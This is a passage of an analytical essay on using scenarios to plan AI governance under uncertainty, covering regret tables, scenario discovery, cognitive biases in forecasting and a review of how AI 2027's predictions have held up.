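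The 2026 register includes a scenario for "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years. The scenario still assumes that up to half the population has symptoms, though officials now say the share could be higher or lower. Officials also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services. A 2023 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a wider range of scenarios and more attention to how risks interact.

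### A worst case that became the baseline

Climate researchers designed a pathway called RCP8.5 as a very high emissions case and gave it no probability. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap by 2100. Many later studies mistakenly treated the pathway as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies.

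The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 to using RCP8.5 as a baseline. They argued that reaching it would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that policies already in place pointed to about 3 °C of warming. The choice of baseline changes the apparent value of a policy. For example, a policy that would limit warming to 2.5 °C prevents 2 °C of warming when measured against a baseline of 4.5 °C, but only 0.5 °C against a baseline of 3 °C.

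Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020, arguing that it closely matched cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and remained useful for planning to mid-century. The climate could also respond more strongly than expected, for example if thawing soils release more carbon, so lower human emissions could still bring severe warming. These are good reasons to study the pathway, but not to expect it to happen.

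People misused climate scenarios published without probabilities, as Schneider had warned. A severe scenario is convenient for research because its effects stand out from natural variation, and each new study makes it more familiar. British health officials state that their worst cases are not predictions, but a caveat in a methods chapter is easily lost when others copy the scenario into a table. An AI scenario's rough probability, or the reason none is given, should appear beside its name wherever it is used. A study that measures the benefit of a safety rule against a takeover scenario should also measure it against an ordinary year.

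### Neglect of probability

In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when people think about vivid disasters, strong emotions can make them focus on how bad an outcome is and give little attention to how likely it is. He called this "probability neglect". He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the penalty was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18.

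A scenario in which AI causes human extinction could attract nearly the same resources at a probability of 1 in a million as at 1 in 100. The experiment used small stakes and ordinary participants, so it does not show how a ministry would behave. However, a planning method that deliberately leaves out probabilities has no obvious way to correct a tendency to neglect them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold but often unsupported claims, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would occur. They argue that this literature gives too little attention to infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies, and that its speculation harms efforts to regulate damage that AI is already doing. They want researchers to shift their focus from the greatest possible harm to the conditions under which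 people build and use AI.

Their evidence concerns the quality of arguments, which matters because a weak argument for a catastrophe should not put it in a national plan. It is limited evidence about the danger itself. They searched for papers in September 2024 and covered only journals and other publications in two academic databases, though they note that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. A review of papers also cannot show how governments would have spent their time and money if nobody had written about extinction.

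Those who defend attention to rare, extreme outcomes point first to irreversible harm. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, a year of testing would reveal whether it is, and releasing it now would bring 10 units of extra benefit. If people could repair the damage after a year, the harm might be 100 units, for an expected loss of 2, and early release would be worthwhile. If the damage were permanent and the harm were 1,000 units, the same 2 percent chance would give an expected loss of 20, and waiting would be better. Sunstein himself accepts this reasoning and has argued for special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

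Without a record of past cases, a very low risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 but concedes a 1 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed. If a flaw would mean the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described this problem for risks with very high stakes.

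This argument needs a limit, because anyone can invent a disaster and claim a 1 percent chance that its risk has been underestimated. It is convincing when there is a specific reason to doubt the low estimate, such as disagreement among experts about how AI systems will behave. Carpenter and colleagues similarly warn that imagining the end of the world in an exercise does not justify the most restrictive rule, and that planners should also consider how people would respond.

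The objection that worst-case scenarios distort priorities is strongest when measures against a remote catastrophe use up money or political attention needed to address present harms, and weaker when the measures help with both. An office with the staff and authority to investigate serious AI incidents would be useful after a fraud, a hospital failure or the escape of a model, and its budget would not depend on the probability of any one of them.

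## Testing policies across many scenarios

Robust decision making is a method for finding measures, such as an office for investigating AI incidents, that would be useful in almost every future, and for checking where they would fail. Analysts start with the policies under discussion and work out how each would perform in a large number of futures. They assign probabilities to those futures later or not at all. In most planning, analysts first agree on the probabilities of different futures and then choose the policy with the best average result.

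Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed the method at RAND for decisions whose effects last for decades. They wanted analysts to consider hundreds to millions of futures because any single story about the next century is bound to be wrong. They call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, by the standards of the various parties to the decision, even if it isn't the best strategy in any of those futures.

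The work goes in a loop:

1. The parties list the policies, the uncertain factors outside their control and the goals by which they will judge success.
2. A program calculates how every policy turns out in every future.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which each policy misses its goals.
4. The parties revise the policies and run the test again.

Step 2 requires a rule for working out the outcome of each policy in each future. Water and energy planners often have simulation models for this, though Lempert and colleagues also accept rules supplied by experts or a look-up table. Nobody has a trusted model of how licensing AI developers would affect fraud or cyberattacks, so an AI study has to rely on people's judgments of the outcomes. Ten factors with three states each have 59,049 configurations, so a study of three policies would need 177,147 judgments. A small table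 is enough to show the reasoning.

### The worst loss and the largest regret

Suppose a government is choosing whether to wait, prepare for AI emergencies, or require a strict licence for powerful models. The table gives a made-up loss for each policy in three scenarios, including the harm AI does and the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Plateau | Widespread misuse | Very fast progress | Worst loss |
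|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Emergency preparation | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

A cautious government might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is licensing, because its loss never exceeds 50. But comparing only worst-case losses leaves out that, under a plateau, licensing costs 40 units and prevents nothing.

Regret takes such costs into account. It measures how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario:

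regret = loss of the policy − smallest loss any policy achieves in that scenario

The smallest losses are 0 under a plateau, 25 under misuse and 50 under very fast progress. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

| Policy | Plateau | Widespread misuse | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Emergency preparation | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

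A government that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose preparation. It is within 10 units of the best policy in all three scenarios, though it is not the best in any of them.

The table also shows that the disagreement that matters is over what licensing would cost in the plateau scenario. Licensing has regret only in that scenario, so it would rank above preparation if people thought it would cost less than 10 units there instead of 40. A software company and a consumer group may never agree on how likely misuse is, but they could use the cost of licensing in aviation or medicine to debate this estimate.

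### Who chooses the columns

Now suppose the government's advisers consider a plateau implausible and delete that column. Licensing has the smallest loss in both remaining scenarios, so its regret is zero, while preparation's largest regret is still 10. Licensing is then the best choice under either rule. This result comes only from the advisers' decision to drop a scenario, since the other numbers are the same and they have learned nothing new about licensing.

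People therefore have a reason to argue about which scenarios to include. A developer that wants to avoid licensing will insist on a scenario in which AI progress plateaus, and a campaigner for licensing will call that scenario unrealistic. Even a careful government can leave out the plateau by accident, for example by borrowing the five British scenarios for 2030, none of which has progress stopping altogether.

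Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include a future when they are unsure whether it is possible. Leaving it out would mean that nobody examines it. If it is included and decides the result, the group can examine it closely and remove it if it proves impossible. In the example, this means keeping the plateau and telling the minister that the choice between licensing and preparation depends on it.

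The list of policies can matter as much. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 90, 70 and 15. Its largest regret is 90, so nobody who compares regrets would choose it. But it lowers the best achievable loss under very fast progress from 50 to 15, which raises preparation's regret there from 10 to 45. Licensing's largest regret remains 40, so adding the halt changes the preferred policy from preparation to licensing.

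The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, but he also described several faults in this rule. According to Lempert and colleagues, he noted that it can react too strongly to improbable disasters and that, in a group, it gives a view the same weight whether one member holds it or fifty do. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for strategies with small regret over most futures and several sets of values, rather than applying the rule mechanically, and they report the futures in which the chosen strategy does badly.

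### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

A table covering thousands of futures is too large to read column by column. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published a way to summarise the futures in which a policy fails, called scenario discovery. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes its purpose as finding sets of conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define the resulting scenarios as sets of future states in which proposed policies fail to meet their goals. The scenarios therefore depend on which policy is tested.

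Suppose the government sets a limit on acceptable losses and tests emergency preparation against the 20 configurations that passed the consistency matrix. Losses exceed the limit in six. Four of these combine self-accelerating progress with either national governance or no governance, so the danger may start in a foreign laboratory that the government cannot enter. The other two combine steady progress with open weights, so the government cannot withdraw a model after an attack.

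An analyst wants a short description that captures these failures, and can judge it by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the share of futures fitting the description that are failures.

| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress does not plateau | 14 | 6 | 100% | 43% |
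| Progress accelerates itself | 6 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Progress accelerates itself without binding international governance | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

The broad description covers every failure, but most of the futures it includes turn out fine, so it would cause many false alarms. The narrowest description includes only failures but misses the two with open weights. The analyst can add a separate description for those two, "steady progress with open weights", which has a coverage of 33 percent and a density of 100 percent. The government then has two weaknesses to repair, each needing a different remedy.

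For larger studies, analysts usually use the patient rule induction method. This algorithm starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, so that failures make up a growing share of the remaining runs. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free modelling software EMA Workbench, follows Bryant and Lempert's original analysis. Its data contain 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 percent. Its coverage is only about 51 percent, which means that about half of the cases of interest lie outside it. The box also restricts six factors at once, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind.

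Analysts therefore also consider interpretability, which falls as the number of conditions rises. Lempert's slides for Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) describe the algorithm as reporting many alternative boxes for people to choose from, each with its own mix of coverage, density and interpretability. Someone planning an alarm system would probably accept low density to miss no failures, while an analyst trying to persuade a finance minister might prefer two conditions that almost always lead to failure.

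A box with many conditions may also reflect accidents in the sample. DMDU Society's *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), slides from a society for researchers on deep uncertainty, describes how the algorithm tends to overfit in this way. A test from Bryant and Lempert, also described there, checks for each condition whether the box could have reached its density by chance if that condition made no difference. A box is discarded if any of its conditions fails the test. The slides also suggest running the algorithm on small groups of factors, which shows how much coverage and density a simpler description would lose.

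Coverage and density are shares of runs, and analysts often draw the runs evenly across the range of each factor. A density of 100 percent therefore means that the policy failed in every simulated future of that kind, but it doesn't indicate how likely such futures are.

### Revising the policy

After finding the weaknesses, the parties change the policy and test it again. In their study of global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues found no fixed strategy that was robust, so they turned to adaptive strategies, which change in response to agreed signals. In the AI example, the government could prepare for emergencies now and bring in licensing only if automated fraud or AI's share of AI research passes a set level. If this works, the losses in the three scenarios might be 10, 27 and 54, which are no higher than those from simple preparation under a plateau and lower in the other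 two scenarios.

This depends on the signal arriving early enough to act on. If parliament needs two years to pass a licensing law and progress accelerates within one, the loss under very fast progress goes back to 60. An adaptive policy for AI may therefore require parliament to pass the law in advance, to take effect when officials confirm the signal.

An early RAND study of climate policy compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither, in a model with thirty uncertain factors. The researchers kept 1,611 futures that matched the main economic trends from 1950 to 2000 but differed by as much as tenfold in emissions by the middle of the century. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination did best, and where it came second its regret was small. While the researchers wrote up the results,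 a program searched the factors they had not examined for a future that would contradict the conclusion, and it found none.

AI planners could copy that last step at low cost by hiring a second team to look for futures in which the favoured policy fails. They could not check their models against history in the same way. A model that reproduces fifty years of growth and energy use has passed at least one test, but there are no records of transformative AI with which to reject a bad model. If a group disagrees about a relationship, such as whether broad deployment strengthens or weakens regulation, it would have to run the whole test under both assumptions.

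### Convergence Analysis's proposal

Convergence Analysis proposes that researchers judge AI governance strategies across several scenarios to complement forecasting. It argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting skill has produced reliable predictions about AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, for example, forecasts on the Metaculus platform only narrowly beat chance. Testing strategies first would also show which forecasts planners need. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, they need to know how likely those scenarios are.

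Convergence Analysis builds scenarios by combining "strategic parameters", such as the time until transformative AI or the difficulty of making AI systems safe. It suggests judging a strategy within a scenario against either threat models, which describe how an existential catastrophe might come about, or theories of victory, which describe how people might avert one. It prefers theories of victory because it considers designing a strategy to reach one outcome easier than designing one to avoid many. It also wants these theories to be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

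Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination of at most about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached this limit when they studied how well EU competition law would work under different forms of AI development. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, so they judged the law against one variable at a time. This approach misses interactions between variables. For example, most people might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but an early arrival could be better if the safety problems are easy.

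For larger sets, Convergence Analysis points to the four futures of Kilian and colleagues, which it says capture how the parameters depend on one another. Those futures differ mainly in severity, though, so testing a strategy against them would show little about particular combinations of parameters. Convergence Analysis also discusses a diagram by Clarke and colleagues that connects 26 parameters to the probability of existential catastrophe. Researchers can represent a strategy in the diagram as a change to one parameter, but Convergence Analysis warns that the diagram is fragile because so much has to be right from the start.

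The proposal sets out a research programme but does not rank any strategies. Scenario discovery would remove the limit of four to six parameters, since a program can search millions of combinations, but only if someone writes down how each strategy performs in each combination. The theories of victory could help by defining "success" in a way that two researchers would apply consistently.

### A pilot with government capabilities

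In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of this kind. They tested government capabilities, rather than whole policies, against their library of severe crisis scenarios. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. Within each threat class, the scenarios vary in three yes-or-no features chosen from a list of six. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For cyberattacks, they were whether someone intends the harm, whether access is concentrated and whether the AI acts without human approval.

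The researchers judged whether each scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could field it at short notice, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales, and wrote down their reasons before the scores. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, since a single complete set of ratings would cover 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario.

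They ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed and at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
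| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing conditions in an existential scenario |

"No-regret" has a different meaning here from regret in the loss table, because the rule does not compare a capability with the best alternative.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which containing deployed systems scored highest, at 0.32 (about nine of the 28 scenarios), and institutional mobilisation scored 0.04 (one scenario). Containment ends a few crises, while coordination helps a little in most of them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable in a full study, a government could start building the leading capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept.

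The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective, so they reuse the same scores and would probably produce similar rankings whatever the scores were. The fifth, which has a stricter test of effectiveness, ranked the capabilities differently. The worst-case ranking is also based on seven existential scenarios, so a single scenario changes a capability's share by 14 percentage points.

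The pilot produced other provisional findings. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, but only 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can help. The capabilities that only existential scenarios required were all ways of containing computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. The researchers also compared their scenario library with the five British worlds for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

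Mengesha and colleagues describe their study as underpowered and treat the specific rankings as tentative. The ratings are informed guesses where no government has ever acted, and another team would have drawn up a different library. The method shows what a government would need, but it does not measure what any particular government has or indicate when to invest. They also tried language models as raters, but want researchers to check such ratings against expert judgement before relying on them.

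The design is also limited because every scenario in the library is a crisis, so the pilot resembles the loss table without its plateau column. A capability therefore ranks no lower if a government builds it at great expense and never uses it. This matters little for naming a lead institution in advance, which costs almost nothing, but it matters a great deal for a power to shut down data centres, which could deter investment even if no crisis comes.

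### Hidden weights

Critics of these methods object that planners who leave out probabilities still use them, because counting the share of scenarios in which a capability helps treats every scenario as equally likely. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without weights, the mix of scenarios in the library becomes the implicit weighting. On the American planning list, where 12 of the 15 emergencies involved terrorism, a capability useful only against terrorists would have scored 80 percent, and one useful only in the other three emergencies would have scored 20 percent.

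The loss table shows how easily this can happen. With equal weights, the average loss is 33 for preparation, 38 for licensing and 53 for waiting. An analyst might split the very fast progress scenario into three, led by an American company, a Chinese company and a government, each with the same losses as the original. The averages would then be 44 for preparation and 43 for licensing, so licensing would come out ahead because the analyst described one future in more detail. Duplicating a scenario this way does not change comparisons of worst losses or largest regrets, but removing one can.

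The objection is strongest against methods that count scenarios. Lempert and colleagues reply that analysts can first reduce the problem to a few important uncertainties, then bring in probabilities and ask how far these would have to move to change the conclusion. In the loss table, preparation has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of a plateau is between 25 and 75 percent, however the rest is divided between misuse and very fast progress. Licensing is best below about 14 percent, and waiting is best above 80 percent. The split between the other scenarios matters only in the gaps between these ranges. A committee whose members put the chance of a plateau anywhere from 30 to 70 percent could therefore agree on preparation without settling their dispute. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the method's aim as better decisions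 rather than better predictions.

Scenario discovery makes the same reply possible when there are thousands of configurations. In the earlier example, preparation failed whenever progress accelerated itself without binding international governance. Suppose an agreement with other governments to share warnings and shut down dangerous systems would add 3 units of loss in every future and prevent 30 in the futures where preparation failed. The agreement would be worth having if the combined probability of those futures exceeded 10 percent. Experts would only have to judge whether it did, instead of estimating a probability for every configuration.

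Experts may still disagree about whether the probability is above 10 percent. Marginal forecasts for the two conditions can leave a range from far below 10 percent to far above it, as the panel's figures for fast, broad and weakly governed AI did. If the experts fall on both sides of the threshold, the parties can look for a cheaper agreement. An agreement that cost 1 unit instead of 3 would be worth having at any probability above about 3 percent, and more of the experts might accept that the probability is that high.

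## Effects on judgement and the record of AI scenarios

The description of a combination can affect whether experts put it above or below a threshold. Experiments since the 1970s show that people often judge a future more probable after imagining it or reading about it in detail. Scenario writers use this effect to make neglected dangers seem real, but it can also distort the estimates planners ask for afterwards.

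### Detail makes a future seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the second event and 0.14 percent for the first.

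Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983, in the paper that named the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. On average, they gave a 2.2 percent probability to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second description gives a cause for the flood, which readers of the first have to think of themselves. Adding a detail to a scenario can therefore make it more convincing even though it becomes less probable.

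The analysts in Istanbul didn't contradict themselves, because each saw only one version. A minister who reads one long scenario is in the same position. The paper also suggests a partial remedy. People were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of those asked, 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent did. Forecasters may benefit in the same way from imagining 100 possible futures and counting those that fit a scenario, though the experiment did not test that.

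In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between making the AI 2027 scenario likely and making it specific, and says the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo argues that writing out a possibility can change one's mind about it, because sometimes the plot has holes that nobody can fix, and sometimes each step of a future that had seemed crazy turns out to make sense.

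The Istanbul result is a reason to distrust the second of these experiences. A writer who discovers an overlooked cause has learned something, but a story can also seem more probable only because it reads smoothly. One check is to compare the probability of the story with that of its outcome alone. If a forecaster reads a story about a stolen AI model and puts the chance of theft followed by an arms race at 30 percent, they must put the chance of an arms race by any route at 30 percent or more. A forecaster who finds that too high should lower the estimate for the story.

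### Imagining an event

Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In his 1978 paper he reported that each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did. He found a similar effect when people imagined how a college football team's season would go. The participants received no new evidence about the candidates or the team. Carroll attributed the effect to people judging an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind.

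If so, events that are hard to picture should seem less likely after people try to picture them. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues tested this in 1985 with an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

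The effect on AI forecasts could therefore go in either direction. Most people can easily picture a criminal phoning them with a copy of a relative's voice, but few can picture officials gradually losing the ability to check what automated systems tell them. A workshop that spends an hour on each may leave participants too worried about the first and too relaxed about the second. Unlike the neglect of probability that Sunstein described, this effect changes the estimate itself, so asking people to pay attention to probabilities would not correct it.

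### Several scenarios at once

Scenario planners usually answer that they present several futures so that no single one dominates. Paul Schoemaker tested this defence in a 1993 paper by asking business students for confidence ranges, meaning a low and a high figure between which they were fairly sure an uncertain quantity would fall. People usually make such ranges too narrow. The students' ranges generally widened after they worked with scenarios, which helps anyone who was overconfident, but scenarios they found too extreme to believe did not have this benefit. Schoemaker argues that the method uses the bias towards believing a coherent story to reduce the bias of overconfidence.

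Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises made the better forecasters less accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on two decades of experts' predictions, he describes exercises in which specialists and non-specialists considered the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. They divided the broad possibilities into more detailed scenarios and judged how likely each one was. The probabilities rose until those of mutually exclusive futures summed to more than 1. The better forecasters, whom Tetlock calls foxes, draw on many ideas and were affected most because they could see merit in almost every scenario. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, dismissed the scenarios that did not fit it and changed their estimates less.

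Tversky and Derek Koehler measured the same effect on an ordinary question in 1994. Students estimated, on average, a 58 percent probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent.

Such totals fail the coherence test for probabilities, but scaling them back to 1 doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose a forecaster gives very fast AI progress a probability of 0.5 and everything else 0.5. A workshop then splits very fast progress into versions led by an American company, a Chinese company and a government, and the forecaster gives them 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. The total is now 1.15. Dividing each probability by 1.15 brings the total back to 1 but leaves very fast progress at 0.57, higher than before, only because the workshop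 described it in more detail. Studies of AI risk usually divide the dangerous futures more finely than the quiet ones, so this error probably makes their estimates of danger too high. A safer procedure is to ask for the broad probabilities first and then have the forecaster divide each among its versions.

Leaving scenarios out causes the opposite error. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, participants attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. Someone who studies five AI scenarios will probably give similarly little weight to the ones left out.

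The superforecasters filled in a form that required the probabilities of their 16 combinations of events to sum to 100 percent from the start. Such a form prevents the inflation Tetlock found, in which the probabilities of separate scenarios add up to more than 100 percent. It does not limit how much vivid events affect the extinction risk forecasters assign to each combination.

### Evidence on decisions

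Most of the evidence that scenario planning improves decisions comes from case studies, often written by people who took part in the exercises. Clare Harries noted this in a 2003 review and asked what counts as a good decision, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. Twenty years later, Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette examined earlier reviews and still found little firm evidence about which types of scenario planning work.

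In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with about 250 management students. Those who went through a full scenario process were less swayed by the wording of a problem and made better decisions by the researchers' measure. The decisions were about a classroom case and were never carried out, so the study could not show whether they would have worked. In 2001 Robert Phelps and two colleagues compared British companies and found tentative signs that those using scenarios did better on some financial measures. However, well-run firms may also be more likely to plan, which would produce the same pattern.

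Fewer studies have tested whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate, and their results are less favourable. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol found in 1987 that giving people several scenarios did not make their sales forecasts more accurate. In 2019 Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen demand forecasts and the production decisions based on them. These studies concern familiar products with sales records, where a forecaster who follows the data does well. Transformative AI has no such record for scenarios to distract people from, so they may do less harm there, but nobody has tested whether they help. A forecasting group could test this cheaply by giving half of a panel a detailed AI scenario and comparing both halves' estimates with what happens over the next two years.

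### A scenario from 2021

The best available record for AI comes from one author. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, described each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo started from the present, wrote what seemed the most plausible continuation for each year, and built the next year on it. He worked forwards because most stories begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it.

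*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for the first three years. Its author judged 19 fully correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. These totals are summed from the yearly figures because the published totals for the last two groups are miscounted. Accuracy fell for later years, with seven of nine predictions fully correct for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The counts are rough because the grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after Lifland had seen them.

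One of the hits was the size of the largest training run of 2024, which Kokotajlo put at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader of the review suggested Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, as the best comparison. Kokotajlo also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and developers to have several copies of a model check one another's work before giving an answer, which he called a bureaucracy. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be once a model could predict text well, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

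Most of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were about events outside AI laboratories. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it continued. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until political groups used separate technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but he is unsure because propagandists don't publish their results. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* identifies two timing errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024 as he predicted, and an AI system first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The grader also had the impression that the technical predictions did better than the social ones.

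### AI 2027 after eighteen months

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in the same way, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. They discarded a complete first version, then added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* has the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached it by October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Overall, they estimated that progress was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions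 to be on schedule.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gave 75 percent, with a median of 84, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was growing nearly as fast as predicted. The authors preferred the category average to keep computing power from dominating. This is reasonable because seven predictions that follow from one trend are closer to one success than to seven.

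In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, the best-known of which had gone badly. The table gives some of the items graded in the two reviews.

| Item | In *AI 2027* | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
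| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Early 2026, a chapter on automated coding | Coding agents speed up AI research | Very close |
| Mid-2026, a chapter on China | China merges its AI projects and pours resources into them | No sign of it by August |
| Public attention to AI | Rises | No rise in the chosen survey |

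The authors call the last item their biggest error but doubt the measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. That is a fair point, but graders who question a measure only when a prediction fails will score their forecasts too highly.

Less quantitative outside reviews have reached similar conclusions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting that agents would do well in coding and research while consumers made little use of them. The forecasting firm FutureSearch, whose own timeline was longer, found an unnerving number of parallels with real events but warned that it could not measure how many details of a story were right. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic and the authors disagreed about a score of 17 percent for how much AI speeds up research. The authors explained that they had mainly revised their estimate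 of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The low score therefore reflects a bad starting estimate more than slow progress since then.

Others reject the story's direction. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction, and the risk specialist Malcolm Murray said that real-world inertia would delay change across society. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) makes opposing forecasts, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. That prediction will be a better test than the results so far, because the graded part of *AI 2027* covers the years on which its authors and their critics disagreed least.

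When progress is slower than a scenario predicted, the scenario's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of other forecasts. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A scenario that ran ahead of events by a quarter may therefore have been more accurate than many cautious forecasts.

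The authors have changed their forecasts without changing the story. They lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

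### What a partly correct story shows

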